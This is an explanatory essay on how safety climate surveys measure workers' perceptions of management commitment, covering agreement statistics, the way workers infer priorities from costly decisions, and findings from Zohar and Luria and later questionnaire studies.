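# Perceived management commitment in safety climate research, and whether its surveys could be used in AI labs

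## What safety climate is and how it is measured

Safety climate is the shared perception among members of an organization or work group of how much it prioritizes safety over competing goals such as speed and cost. Researchers have measured it with questionnaires since the psychologist Dov Zohar's 1980 study of industrial companies. Employers and regulators use the results to compare workplaces and to look for safety problems before they show up in injury records.

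A hypothetical metalworking plant has posters on every wall that read "Safety comes first". When an order is running late, the foreman removes the guards around the cutting blades because they slow the work. The plant manager sees this and does nothing, and the order ships. Inspectors find real plants like this one. In a case publicized by the U.S. Department of Labor (2021), a maker of metal roofing removed the guards from its machines because the guards left marks on the panels, and an operator lost part of a hand.

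A researcher surveying the plant would give workers a list of statements and ask how far they agree with each, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Zohar and Luria (2005) tested a questionnaire of this kind on Israeli factory workers in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*. Several of its statements fit this case, including that top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule", considers safety when setting production speed, and corrects hazards quickly even at a cost. Workers who saw the guards being removed would probably circle a 1 or a 2 for these statements, regardless of what was written on the posters.

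### Culture, attitudes, risk and speaking up

People most often confuse safety climate with safety culture. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, describe an organization's climate as employees' perceptions of what it expects of them, and its culture as their shared motives, identities and values. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, point out that people can consciously report their perceptions of climate, while the assumptions behind a culture are mostly implicit. They treat climate as the surface of the culture at one moment. Climate and culture can also change at different speeds. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, gives the example of a company whose climate is good while operations run smoothly but weakens when they fall behind and someone tells an employee to skip scheduled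 maintenance. A survey taken while operations run smoothly may therefore give too favorable a picture of the company.

The terms "safety culture" and "safety climate" are used loosely. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Culture* (2017) counts actions and behavior as part of safety culture, along with values. Vu and De Cieri (2015), in *A review and evaluation of safety culture and safety climate measurement tools*, searched for every publicly available questionnaire on either subject and found 220. Most of those with "culture" in their titles measured climate, so one has to read a questionnaire's items to know which it measures.

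Safety climate also differs from personal attitudes to safety. Workers answer safety climate items by describing their workplace. Someone who agrees that "Accidents happen whatever you do" is expressing a personal belief, and two workers at neighboring machines can differ on it for reasons unrelated to the plant. Griffin and Curcuruto report on a 2006 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Sharon Clarke. In that analysis, questionnaires that measured only perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that also measured attitudes.

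Safety climate is also separate from how dangerous the job is. A roofing crew under a careful manager can have a good climate even though its work is dangerous. Many older questionnaires included statements such as "My job is hazardous". *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) objects that such items distort the measured link between climate and injuries. Dangerous jobs produce more injuries under any management, so if a questionnaire scores danger as bad climate, part of the link it finds comes from the danger itself. The researchers gathered 1,504 items from 62 published questionnaires and discarded 570 because they concerned personal beliefs, the respondent's own conduct, the nature of the job or something else outside the definition of safety climate. They also removed duplicates, badly worded items and items that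 suited only one industry, which left 133, and from these they built a 30-item questionnaire.

Psychological safety, a term from research on teams, is the feeling that one can speak up, admit a mistake or disagree without being punished or humiliated. Safety climate, by contrast, concerns the priority given to preventing harm. Workers in the plant with the missing guards might feel free to complain about them and still conclude that the deadline will come first. Some safety climate items do overlap with psychological safety. Zohar and Luria ask whether top management listens carefully to workers' ideas about safety, and Beus and colleagues ask whether the supervisor and work group discuss safety issues openly. A crew that is afraid to talk will score low on those items too.

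### Actual, declared and perceived commitment

Three things go by the name of "management commitment", and a survey measures only one of them directly.

Management's actual commitment shows in its decisions, such as which deadlines it lets slip, how long it leaves a machine idle for repair, and whether the safety officer can stop a production line. These decisions reveal how management ranks its goals, which researchers call the enacted priority. Management declares its commitment, or espoused priority, in posters, speeches and written policy. Perceived management commitment is the workers' judgment of how much management puts safety ahead of competing goals. Safety can have a high espoused priority and a low enacted one, and perceived commitment then depends on how workers interpret the two.

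A climate score is evidence about management's conduct only as far as workers can see that conduct and interpret it correctly. Workers might underrate a company that spends heavily on a pressure-relief system they never see, and overrate one that hands out new helmets while it cuts back on inspections. Intentions are even harder to judge, because a plant manager who fought for a repair budget and was refused looks much the same to workers as one who never asked.

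The questionnaires also do not perfectly separate what management says from what it does. Zohar and Luria's 16 items on top management include some about declarations, such as whether it regularly holds safety-awareness events and gives workers a lot of information on safety. Suppose the workers in the plant with the posters gave the highest mark on those two items and the lowest on the other fourteen. Their average would be 1.5 on the five-point scale, a small increase over the 1.0 for a plant with no campaign.

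"Management" can mean top management or a worker's direct supervisor, and the two may send different signals, so Zohar and Luria use two questionnaires of 16 items each. Organization-level climate is workers' perception of the policies and procedures that top management actually puts into practice. Group-level climate is their perception of their direct supervisor's practice, measured with items such as "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Supervisors can differ because no procedure covers every situation, and most leave open what to do when safety and output conflict. In the 36 plants of the 2005 study, the two climates had a correlation of 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step. Workers' views of the company and of the supervisor were therefore related but far from identical.

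Zohar and Luria found that when a group's climate differed sharply from the company's, the group's was higher in 84 percent of cases. They inferred that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter on safety more readily than one who is laxer. That inference needs some caution, because the raw average in the same study was lower for supervisors (3.37) than for top management (3.69).

### From answers to a score

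To calculate the climate level, the researcher averages each worker's answers over all the items, then averages those scores across the unit, which may be a crew, a department or a whole company. Beus and colleagues reworded items where necessary to refer to the work group and its supervisor, because a climate score is meant to describe the group and an item like "I always wear my goggles" describes only one worker.

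How researchers collect the answers matters as much. Workers who suspect that their foreman will read their answers have a reason to rate him favorably. Zohar and Luria's team had 3,952 workers fill in the questionnaire anonymously during working hours, collected the sheets on the spot, and made sure that management could not learn who had taken part. The response rate was 88 percent. Respondents may also answer carelessly. Beus and colleagues, who recruited their first sample online and paid each participant with a gift card, checked for this by including five absurd statements, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property". They excluded anyone who failed to disagree with three or more of the five, which left 562 of the 1,505 participants.

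An average over a unit means something only if the members see roughly the same thing. A single worker's perception, before any averaging, goes by the name of psychological climate, and it becomes safety climate in the full sense only when others share it. Here are two invented crews of five, answering the item about strictness when work falls behind schedule:

| | Answers | Mean | Variance (s²) | Agreement (rwg) |
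|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Crew B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The variance measures how far the answers scatter around their mean. The last column is the most widely used index of agreement, which for one five-point item is

rwg = 1 − s²/2

The 2 is the variance expected if people picked among the five options at random with equal probability. (For a scale with A options, it is (A² − 1)/12.) An rwg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers vary as much as random ones. Crew A's rwg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

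Bliese's *Multilevel Models in R*, a manual for statistical software, works through real data from 5,400 people in 99 groups. Members of the same group hardly agreed on whether religion was a comfort to them (an average rwg of 0.19), but they agreed well on how many hours they worked (0.74). This is as expected, since a group shares its working hours but need not share a faith. Safety climate research depends on the claim that management's priorities are more like working hours, which group members have in common, than like religious faith.

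By convention, researchers treat 0.70 or more as good agreement. This cutoff has little justification. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) traces it to what amounted to a phone call. A more serious problem is that the version of the index for questionnaires with many items rises with the number of items. If Crew B answered ten items, each with the same variance of 1.5, its index would be 0.77, which is above the cutoff. With thirty items, it would be 0.91. The median agreement values of 0.97 to 0.99 that Beus and colleagues report for their 30 items are therefore compatible with real consensus, but they are much weaker evidence of it than they appear.

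Climate strength is how closely a group's members agree in their answers. Zohar and Luria measure it by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) with its sign reversed. Crews A and B have the same climate level, but A's climate is stronger. A strong climate can be a bad one, as in a crew whose members all agree that safety comes last. In Zohar and Luria's plants, climates with higher levels also tended to be stronger, with correlations of 0.35 for companies and 0.32 for groups. Part of this may be arithmetic, because, as O'Neill notes, a group whose average is near the end of the scale has little room to disagree.

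### Do the units differ?

As well as agreement within crews, researchers need to know whether crews differ from one another. If everyone in a company gave the same answers, agreement within crews would be perfect, but the survey could not distinguish one crew from another. The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), measures the share of the total variance in answers that lies between groups rather than between people in the same group. Beus and colleagues surveyed 1,249 people in 186 work groups at a Chilean mining company, a petrochemical company and an American refinery, and found an ICC(1) of 0.22, meaning that differences between groups accounted for 22 percent of the variance.

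That may look weak, but averaging helps. A second figure, ICC(2), gives the reliability of a unit's mean, that is, how far one can trust the differences between the averages of units with k members each:

ICC(2) = k·ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC(1))

The groups in that study had 6.7 members on average. With k = 6.7 and ICC(1) = 0.22, the formula gives 0.65, the value Beus and colleagues report. With the same ICC(1), it gives only 0.53 for groups of four and 0.85 for groups of twenty. Rankings of very small teams by their climate scores therefore partly reflect chance, even if the questionnaire is excellent.

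### Checking the questionnaire

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how few underlying dimensions could explain which items people tend to answer alike. When one dimension underlies nearly all the items, they call it a general factor. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with one another, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Vu and De Cieri follow the common rule that alpha should be at least 0.7. It exceeds 0.9 for both of Zohar and Luria's questionnaires and for the one by Beus and colleagues.

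A set of items can have a high alpha without measuring safety climate. Thirty statements about how dangerous the job is, for example, would correlate strongly with one another. Vu and De Cieri therefore also required a documented method of writing the items, an analysis of their dimensions, and some evidence of validity, such as a correlation with an outcome that climate should predict. Of the 206 questionnaires they assessed, 18 met every requirement.

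The outcome is often workers' own behavior, which researchers divide into safety compliance and safety participation. Compliance means following the rules, such as keeping the guard on or wearing goggles. Participation means voluntary acts that help safety, such as raising a concern or helping a new colleague do a job safely. Researchers commonly ask about both in the same survey as climate. In the study by Beus and colleagues, however, climate and self-reported behavior were so highly correlated (0.70 among individuals and 0.80 among groups) that the researchers could not tell them apart in the data. Similar wording partly explains this. One climate item was "My co-workers always follow safety procedures", and one behavior item was "My workgroup carries out work in a safe manner". Beus and colleagues recommend asking about behavior at another time, using a different response scale, or asking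 someone other than the worker.

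## How workers infer management's priorities from money and time

Workers judge management's commitment from what they can see and hear, such as whether a machine stops for repair and what the supervisor says when an order is late. According to Zohar and his co-authors, workers learn management's priorities by watching what it does when safety conflicts with something else it wants.

### From conflicting goals to behavior

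Safety competes with speed and cost in the short run, although Zohar and Luria accept that the goals may support one another in the long run. When a crew has an order due on Friday, a safety check takes time away from production. Managers therefore have to rank the goals, even if they never state the ranking.

Workers can learn little about management's priorities from a single rule. If a rule requires everyone to wear a harness on the roof, the crew still doesn't know what will happen when the harnesses are half an hour away and the job is late. Workers also face many rules and practices, some of them contradictory. Zohar and Luria argue that workers make sense of them by looking for a pattern across many decisions. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, add that workers attend mostly to situations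 in which safety and productivity conflict. This is reasonable, because careful and careless managers may behave the same way when there is no such conflict.

Workers use the pattern of their supervisors' actions to infer what management will reward. If a supervisor keeps overlooking hazards whenever output falls behind, workers conclude that working fast will earn more approval than working carefully, so they work fast. This happens whenever the pattern is clear and stable, even if the supervisor is not hostile to safety.

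The company controls annual reviews, pay raises and transfers, while the supervisor controls praise, criticism and the better shifts. Zohar and Luria expect the supervisor's rewards to have more influence on behavior, because people give extra weight to consequences that are frequent, immediate and recent. If they are right, an hour a supervisor allows for a repair today should influence workers' behavior more than a safety budget the board approved last winter, even if the budget prevents more accidents.

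On this account, excellent safety manuals don't guarantee a good safety climate, and a plant with thin manuals can still have one if its foreman always stops work to deal with a hazard.

### Why a costly decision tells workers more than a declaration

Zohar and Polachek point out that almost everyone endorses protecting workers' health as a principle, so most companies adopt a formal policy that puts safety first. Many then implement it only in part, a gap between policy and practice that organizational researchers call "decoupling". This lets a company keep the legitimacy the policy earns with outsiders while sparing its daily operations the expense of full implementation. *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* (Zohar, 2014) reports that only 19 percent of daily discussions in 413 high-risk work groups were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules, which suggests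 that the gap can be wide.

When a manager delays an order for safety reasons, workers can infer that the manager is probably committed to safety, because one who cared little about it would seldom accept the loss. A signed safety policy doesn't help workers judge commitment, because uncommitted managers sign it too.

How much workers can learn about management's priorities from a decision depends on how much management gave up, and workers often misjudge that. A very profitable company can spend a million dollars on sensors without giving up anything else it wanted, while a struggling one may make a real sacrifice to replace a single press. Management gives up nothing by delaying work "for safety" if a late supplier had already made the original date impossible. Workers who see only the sensors or the delay will overestimate management's commitment.

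Supervisors can also give up output through what they say, for example by telling a worker to "stop the press until the guard is back on." Zohar and Polachek contrast a supervisor who discusses production targets and ends with a general reminder to work safely with one who brings up the safety rule that matters most for the production problem at hand. They expect the second approach to raise workers' view of how much safety counts, provided that it happens in everyday conversation, where workers have many chances to compare what the supervisor says with what happens afterward. They also stress that workers respond to the message they receive, which may differ from the one the supervisor meant to send.

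### An example with four launches

An invented company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. It plans four weeks of safety testing before it launches each new model. Its last four models were all behind schedule when the testing began:

| Launch | Testing planned | Testing done | Launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 1 week | Kept |
| 2 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | Kept |
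| 3 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Three weeks late |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 1 week | Kept |

Management chose safety in one conflict out of four, a ratio of 0.25. A fifth launch that was well ahead of schedule would not count toward the ratio, because full testing would not have delayed it.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not part of Zohar's account, shows why the pattern is more informative than any one launch. Suppose that a committed management protects testing in 80 percent of such conflicts and an uncommitted one in 20 percent, and that a new engineer starts out thinking the two equally likely. After the first launch, the probability that management is committed falls from 50 to 20 percent. That leaves room for doubt, because a committed management might have had an unusual reason to cut the testing that time. After all four launches, the probability is

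(0.8 × 0.2³) / (0.8 × 0.2³ + 0.2 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. If both kinds of management would have put up a poster saying "Patients first", the poster does not change the figure at all.

The engineer now finds a possible fault in the fifth model, a week before its launch date. Checking it properly would take a month. If she has concluded that launch dates come first at this company, she will expect irritation for raising the fault and approval for staying quiet, so she may well stay quiet even though nobody has told her to.

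She could misread the record in two ways. The third launch might have been late because a regulator withheld approval, in which case management didn't choose to delay it for safety. She may also give too much weight to recent launches, as Zohar and Luria suppose people do. If the fully tested launch had come last, staff would probably think better of management than the four decisions warrant, and their answers to a survey that month would reflect it.

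### The rival account: repaying a considerate employer

According to social exchange theory, people tend to return favors, so employees who believe that their employer values them and looks after them feel obliged to give something back. Researchers call this belief perceived organizational support. Employees can reciprocate by putting more effort into safety than their job requires.

Hofmann and Morgeson (1999), in *Safety-related behavior as a social exchange*, found that group leaders who felt supported by the organization were more comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors. They also linked organizational support to industrial accidents through safety communication and commitment to safety. *Organizational support for the workforce and employee safety citizenship behaviors* (2017) covers offshore oil and gas workers whose employers ran activities to support their health.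 Workers took these activities as a sign that the company supported them, and this perception was associated with greater commitment to the company and more voluntary safety behavior.

In Zohar's account, workers look at what management gives up for safety and act on what they expect it to reward, while in the exchange account they look at how the company treats them and act out of obligation. Both may be true of the same person, and researchers sometimes include both in one study. In *Predictors of Upward Safety Communication in a Sample of Rail Industry Workers*, Kath, Marks and Ranney consider workers' relationship with their supervisor, feeling valued by the organization, and safety climate together as possible reasons why rail workers feel free to raise concerns.

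In a factory, it is hard to tell whether workers respond well to a safety measure because it benefits them or because of what it shows about management's priorities. A guard on a cutting blade benefits the worker at the machine and is also evidence that management puts safety ahead of speed, so both explanations predict that workers will respond well to it.

The predictions separate when the people at risk are outsiders, such as the patients who depend on the infusion pumps. Testing a pump does the engineers no favor, so on the exchange account it gives them nothing to repay. Here is what each account predicts for two invented employers:

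| Employer | If workers infer priorities | If workers repay good treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and treats staff well, but cuts pump testing | Staff conclude that dates come first and stop pressing for tests | Staff make an extra effort for the company, in whatever way they think it values |
| Treats staff badly, but never cuts pump testing | Staff test carefully, because they expect management to insist on it | Staff do the required tests but volunteer little |

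Social exchange theory does not clearly predict how engineers will respond to a generous employer. Grateful engineers who worry about a product recall might reciprocate by reporting faults, while others who think the company badly needs the sale might reciprocate by meeting the deadline. Gratitude alone therefore does not protect patients, and it could also raise staff's ratings of management on a safety survey.

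Zohar's account applies more easily when outsiders are at risk, since it doesn't require the worker to be the one in danger. It does require staff to see the decisions in which safety conflicts with other goals. It also leaves open how much they care about the result. Whatever the foreman rewards, a worker whose own hand is near the blade has more reason to be careful than an engineer whose mistake would harm a stranger in another city. The rewards workers infer might therefore matter more when the harm falls on outsiders, though this extends the theory and was not tested in these studies.

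### A test in army units

In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, Zohar and Luria (2004) studied army field units, where leaders regularly face conflicts between safety and completing a mission. They tested the central step of the account, which is whether a leader's pattern of decisions shapes subordinates' perceptions. As a proxy for what leaders did, they used the leaders' "scripts", meaning their routine ways of handling particular kinds of situation.

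Climate level was higher in units where the leader's scripts favored safety in a larger share of conflicts. Soldiers agreed more closely, meaning that climate strength was greater, when the scripts were more consistent across situations. Simpler scripts also went with stronger climates. This is what one would expect if soldiers were looking for a pattern. By the same logic, if the pump company's management cut testing at every launch, the climate level would be lower than if it cut testing at three launches out of four, but staff would agree with each other more.

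The link between scripts and climate also depended on the leader's style. It was weaker under transformational leaders, who motivate people through a shared vision and personal attention. Zohar and Luria attribute this to these leaders' closer relationships with their soldiers. Perhaps soldiers who know their leader well have other evidence of his priorities and rely less on his record of decisions.

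This is the most direct support for the inference account among the studies discussed here. However, a script is a proxy for conduct, and a leader may depart from his usual routine when a real mission is at risk. The study also concerned choices between safety and a mission, which often involve time but provide little evidence about whether soldiers pay attention to budgets or staffing.

### What accompanies a good safety climate

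If workers judged management's priorities mainly by money and time, measures of these should be among the strongest correlates of safety climate. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies that covers 38 factors that might shape safety climate. The table gives some of its results for individuals' perceptions (psychological climate). The correlations are corrected for the imprecision of the questionnaires, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw ones.

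| Possible antecedent | Correlation with safety climate | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the relationship with the supervisor | 0.73 | 7 |
| Quality of relationships with the work group | 0.68 | 14 |
| Transactional leadership | 0.67 | 6 |
| General organizational climate | 0.58 | 22 |
| Coworkers' attitudes to safety | 0.55 | 4 |
| Transformational leadership | 0.44 | 22 |
| Control over one's job | 0.44 | 4 |
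| Hazardous environment | −0.34 | 6 |
| Psychological job demands | −0.29 | 9 |
| Job demands overall | −0.23 | 30 |

Relationships and leadership are near the top of the table, and job demands, the closest thing in it to time pressure, are at the bottom. He and colleagues also estimated how much each of six features of the work situation contributed when considered together. The six accounted for 43 percent of the variance in safety climate. Of that explained variance, 41 percent came from general organizational climate, which covers such things as communication and supportive leadership, 21 percent from leadership, and less than 3 percent from job demands.

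Time pressure may still matter despite this result, because "job demands" covers physical effort as well as workload. A nurse who lifts heavy patients all day need not think that her hospital neglects safety. He and colleagues argue that workers who must meet strict deadlines no matter what will infer that safety is not a priority, but the pooled measure covers much more than deadlines. The results also varied widely between studies, and He and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for job demands could be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.03, depending on the setting.

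The high correlations for relationships are also somewhat suspect. Relationships with the supervisor and the work group together accounted for 82 percent of the variance in safety climate, which is extraordinarily high for two things that are not specifically about safety. Overlap between the questionnaires may explain part of this, since a worker who likes her supervisor will probably rate him well on fairness, support and safety alike. Most of the studies also measured the antecedent and the climate at the same time, and He and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their results. Good relationships may not be what improves the safety climate; a supervisor who takes safety seriously may earn better relationships with his crew.

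In the table, transactional leadership had a stronger link with safety climate than transformational leadership did (0.67 against 0.44), which fits the inference account rather well. Transactional leaders make clear what they want, reward it and correct mistakes. If workers are trying to find out what management will reward, a leader who visibly rewards and corrects gives them more evidence. The result is only suggestive, because it rests on just six studies of transactional leadership.

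Personal traits also affect what workers report. The correlation with safety climate was 0.23 for conscientiousness and 0.24 for emotional stability. In three small studies, it reached 0.80 for safety consciousness, a person's own awareness of safety issues. Two engineers who watched the same four launches could therefore rate management differently. Averaging a group's answers removes some of this effect, but not if the company tends to hire people with similar traits.

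Health care was the only industry that He and colleagues could compare with the rest, and there a mistake often harms a patient and not the worker. Most of the links they compared were stronger in health care. The correlation for job demands was −0.28 in health care and −0.14 elsewhere, and for leadership it was 0.54 and 0.39. The stronger link with job demands is consistent with health workers treating time pressure as a sign of their employer's priorities. But it is weak evidence on harm to outsiders, because hospital staff also face dangers of their own and the comparison does not separate these from dangers to patients. He and colleagues suggest instead that the links are stronger because personal relationships matter more in health care.

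### Safety programs in 21 stores

In *Creating safer workplaces* (2004), DeJoy, Schaffer and colleagues studied the determinants of safety climate by surveying 2,208 employees at 21 large stores of an American retail chain, about half of those they invited. The questionnaire covered hazards such as noise and poor lighting, the company's safety policies and programs, and several aspects of its general climate. Together with age, sex, tenure and working hours, these factors explained 55 percent of the variance in safety climate.

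DeJoy and colleagues compared the predictors using partial correlations, which measure how closely each one is related to safety climate when the others are held constant. Safety policies and programs had the strongest partial correlation (0.40), followed by communication (0.24) and organizational support (0.15). The partial correlation was −0.13 for hazardous conditions and close to zero for employees' participation in decisions.

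The high correlation for policies and programs does not necessarily contradict Zohar's view that workers discount formal policy, because the scale mixes declared and enacted priority and the result does not show which of them employees responded to. The items asked how far the company had policies and programs on matters such as safety training, information about hazards, and protective equipment. An employee who has spent a morning in training or received a pair of gloves has seen the company spend time or money on safety. DeJoy and colleagues expected policies and programs to matter for much this reason, as overt actions of management. The survey also did not ask what happened to training when a store was short of staff, which is the kind of situation Zohar would consider most revealing.

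The communication items, by contrast, were not about safety. One was about whether management gave enough notice before changing policies and procedures. These items still predicted safety climate with the safety programs held constant, which suggests that employees' view of safety depends partly on how management treats them in general. This interpretation is closer to the exchange account. The result could also come from a general tendency to rate the employer well or badly, because every measure came from the same questionnaire at the same time, a limitation that DeJoy and colleagues acknowledge.

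### Are money and time the main cues?

These data do not show that workers infer commitment *largely* from money and time. He and colleagues did not analyze companies' safety budgets, safety staff numbers, time set aside for safety work, or histories of layoffs as antecedents. They did include "job resources", but by this they meant control and autonomy in one's job. Their results therefore cannot rank spending against leadership or communication. Spending might matter a great deal and be missing from the table only because researchers seldom measured it.

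The closest thing to a direct result is a 1997 study by Diaz and Diaz-Cabrera, cited by DeJoy and colleagues, in which a company's safety policies were the strongest predictor of its safety climate. Those policies included the availability of resources for safety, but also compliance with standards, training and feedback on safety performance, so the study does not show how well resources alone predict safety climate.

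Workers appear to notice which goal managers sacrifice when safety conflicts with another, and this narrower claim has better support. What managers give up in such a conflict is often time or money. The army study fits this claim, and the negative correlations for job demands fit it more weakly. Neither shows that workers keep track of how much their employer spends on safety. An engineer at the pump company could know that three launches went ahead without full testing but not know what the testing department costs.

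Staffing is especially hard to interpret. When two people do the work of three, a survey will probably show high job demands, but not whether management cut safety work in particular. Layoffs raise the same problem, because a company whose sales have collapsed may dismiss a tenth of its safety staff along with a tenth of everyone else. Workers would have to compare the cuts across departments to learn anything about priorities, and few of them can.

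There is experimental evidence that communication affects workers' perceptions of management's priorities, but such evidence is lacking for resources. In the randomized trial by Zohar and Polachek, safety climate improved after supervisors received feedback on how they talked to their workers about safety and production. This shows that communication can change perceptions without any announced increase in spending. The trial did not vary resources, so it does not show that communication matters more than resources.

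How management responds to reported hazards may be the most informative cue, though it does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Suppose a worker reports a frayed cable, and the supervisor thanks him, has it replaced that afternoon and tells the rest of the crew. The new cable costs perhaps twenty dollars. The worker has learned that his supervisor listens, acts quickly and will stop a machine to fix a hazard. Zohar and Luria's 2005 questionnaire has items on both listening and quick correction, but combines the answers in a single score.

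To separate the cues, researchers could give workers short descriptions of managers who differ independently in what they spend on safety, whether they delay work for it, how they talk about it and how fast they fix reported hazards, and then ask how committed each manager seems. The correlations that DeJoy and colleagues and He and colleagues report can't separate the cues because they come from real workplaces, where a manager who does one of these things usually does the others as well.

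## Questionnaire studies: why management commitment is called the core dimension

Safety climate questionnaires cover management, training, equipment, coworkers, rewards and sometimes how dangerous the job is. Researchers often call perceived management commitment the core dimension of safety climate, but they can mean different things by this. They may mean that it is the theme most questionnaires include, that it is the general factor (the single dimension behind workers' answers to all the other items), or that it predicts safe behavior and accidents better than any other dimension does. A theme could appear in every questionnaire without predicting behavior or accidents, so each claim needs its own evidence.

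### Zohar's 1980 study

Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 industrial organizations in Israel, which he chose to represent different categories of company. According to Zohar and Luria, the questionnaire's themes included the status of safety officers and committees, and whether working safely helped a person's chances of promotion or standing among colleagues. Workers in the same company tended to agree about its safety climate.

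In the study that founded the field, the two dimensions that mattered most in determining a company's climate level were how workers perceived management's attitudes to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production in general. The study therefore did not single out management. The two dimensions are probably related, though, because if a plant treats safety as part of running the line, its managers have probably arranged it that way.

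Zohar compared the climate scores with safety inspectors' rankings of the plants by their safety practices and accident-prevention programs. Guldenmund's *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010) lists the correlations between the two rankings as 0.90 for chemical plants, 0.80 for metal plants and 0.50 for textile plants.

These figures are high, but 20 organizations spread over several industries leave only a few plants in each ranking. Suppose there were five per industry. Two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighboring plants would then have a correlation of 0.90. Of the 120 ways to rank five plants, 27 would give a correlation of 0.50 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least as high as the textile result more than a fifth of the time, and one of 0.90 or more only about 4 percent of the time. The inspectors were also judging safety programs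 rather than counting injuries, and may have responded to the same visible signs as the workers, such as an active safety committee.

### Later questionnaires found different dimensions

Surveys of other workers mostly did not reproduce Zohar's dimensions, as they should have if those dimensions were basic to how people see safety at work. Brown and Holmes (1986) tested them on American production workers and kept three. Dedobbeleer and Béland (1991) surveyed construction workers and found two: management's commitment to safety and workers' involvement in it. Mueller and colleagues (1999), in a conference paper cited by Zohar and Luria, reported a six-dimension model for Zohar's original items. Kines (2011) notes that researchers have largely failed to find a common set of dimensions, and that factor names and item content vary between questionnaires.

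A statistical mistake may explain part of the disagreement. *Deriving the factor structure of safety climate scales* points out that most researchers surveyed workers at a few workplaces and analyzed their answers as if they were independent. But workers at the same plant are describing the same conditions. If their manager is generous with training and stingy with equipment, they will all tend to rate the two differently, and with only a few plants in the sample, researchers could mistake one manager's habits for a general feature of safety climate. The paper calls for multilevel methods, which separate differences between workplaces from differences between the people in them.

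*Measuring safety climate* (2000), a review by Rhona Flin and colleagues, examined 18 questionnaires used in industry. Themes to do with management appeared in 72 percent of them, the safety system and risk each appeared in 67 percent, and work pressure and competence each appeared in a third.

Management appeared in 13 of the 18 questionnaires (72 percent), only one more than the next most common theme (67 percent). How often a theme appears is also weak evidence of its importance, because researchers borrow from one another. More than a quarter of the published items that Beus and colleagues pooled were exact or approximate duplicates. Work pressure, the theme closest to time, was missing from two-thirds of the questionnaires, so most of this early research could not have shown whether time mattered to workers' view of safety.

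### A questionnaire about management alone

In 2005 Zohar and Luria argued that researchers disagreed about the specific dimensions of safety climate but usually identified management commitment as the general factor behind them, so they built their questionnaires to measure only that. They began with 27 items on top management, based on a British code for safety management systems. The items covered what management monitors and enforces, how it promotes learning, and what it declares.

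Factor analysis divided the items into three factors that matched this plan, but workers' scores on the three factors correlated above 0.80 with one another, and many items belonged to more than one factor. Zohar and Luria concluded that a single factor, management's commitment, underlay all three. They then cut the questionnaire to 16 items, whose average correlated 0.94 with the average of all 27, partly because the 16 are among the 27. They took the questionnaire on direct supervisors through the same steps, also cutting it from 27 items to 16.

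This analysis shows that workers who rate management highly on inspections tend to rate it highly on training and information too. It cannot show that management is more central to safety climate than coworkers or the condition of the machines, because every item in one questionnaire begins "Top management in this plant" and every item in the other begins "My direct supervisor".

Zohar and Luria then checked the scores against evidence that did not come from the workers. Their respondents belonged to 401 work groups in 36 small and medium-sized plants that made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. Over the three months after the survey, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded the percentage of behavior that was safe, using a checklist covering items such as handling machines and wearing protective equipment. The average was 66 percent. A senior safety inspector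 separately audited each plant's control of hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances. To check the observers' ratings, the inspector also rated workers' behavior, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84.

| | Inspector's audit of the plant | Observed safe behavior in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-level climate (top management) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Group-level climate (direct supervisor) | 0.20 | 0.38 |

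Ratings of top management correlated with the physical safety of the plant, while ratings of supervisors correlated with what their crews did. Part of this pattern comes from how safety was measured, because an audit gives each plant a single score and cannot reflect differences between crews in the same plant. The correlation of 0.46 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.69 for 36 plants. The plants may not be typical either, since they took part only if their management agreed to a survey during working hours, and managers who cared little about safety had less reason to agree.

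The audit result is still relevant to the question of resources, because controlling noise, fire and toxic substances usually costs money, and Zohar and Luria regard this control as depending on top management. Workers' ratings of top management were therefore related to something that management has to pay for. However, an audit records the state of the plant and does not show who paid for it or when, so a new owner could have inherited excellent ventilation.

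Zohar and Luria also tested how top management's priorities reach the shop floor. After controlling for the risk of each plant's work, they found that organization-level climate predicted how safely groups behaved, though it explained only about 5 percent of the variance. It also predicted group-level climate, explaining 16 percent of the variance. When they added group-level climate to the equation for behavior, organization-level climate was no longer a significant predictor, and the equation explained 19 percent of the variance. They inferred that top management affects behavior through supervisors, who turn its policies into daily practice.

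That is plausible, but workers rated both levels of management in one sitting, so the study cannot show that one climate caused the other. A crew that works safely for its own reasons could also make its supervisor look strict. Survey designers can learn more about a team's behavior by asking about the direct supervisor, and more about the condition of the plant by asking about top management.

### How many items concern money, staff or time?

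Zohar and Luria describe their organization-level items as indicators of how the company allocates its resources. Few of the 16 actually mention a resource:

| Subject | Items about top management |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Provides all the equipment needed to do the job safely |
| Money | Corrects hazards quickly even if it's costly |
| Money and time | Invests a lot of time and money in safety training |
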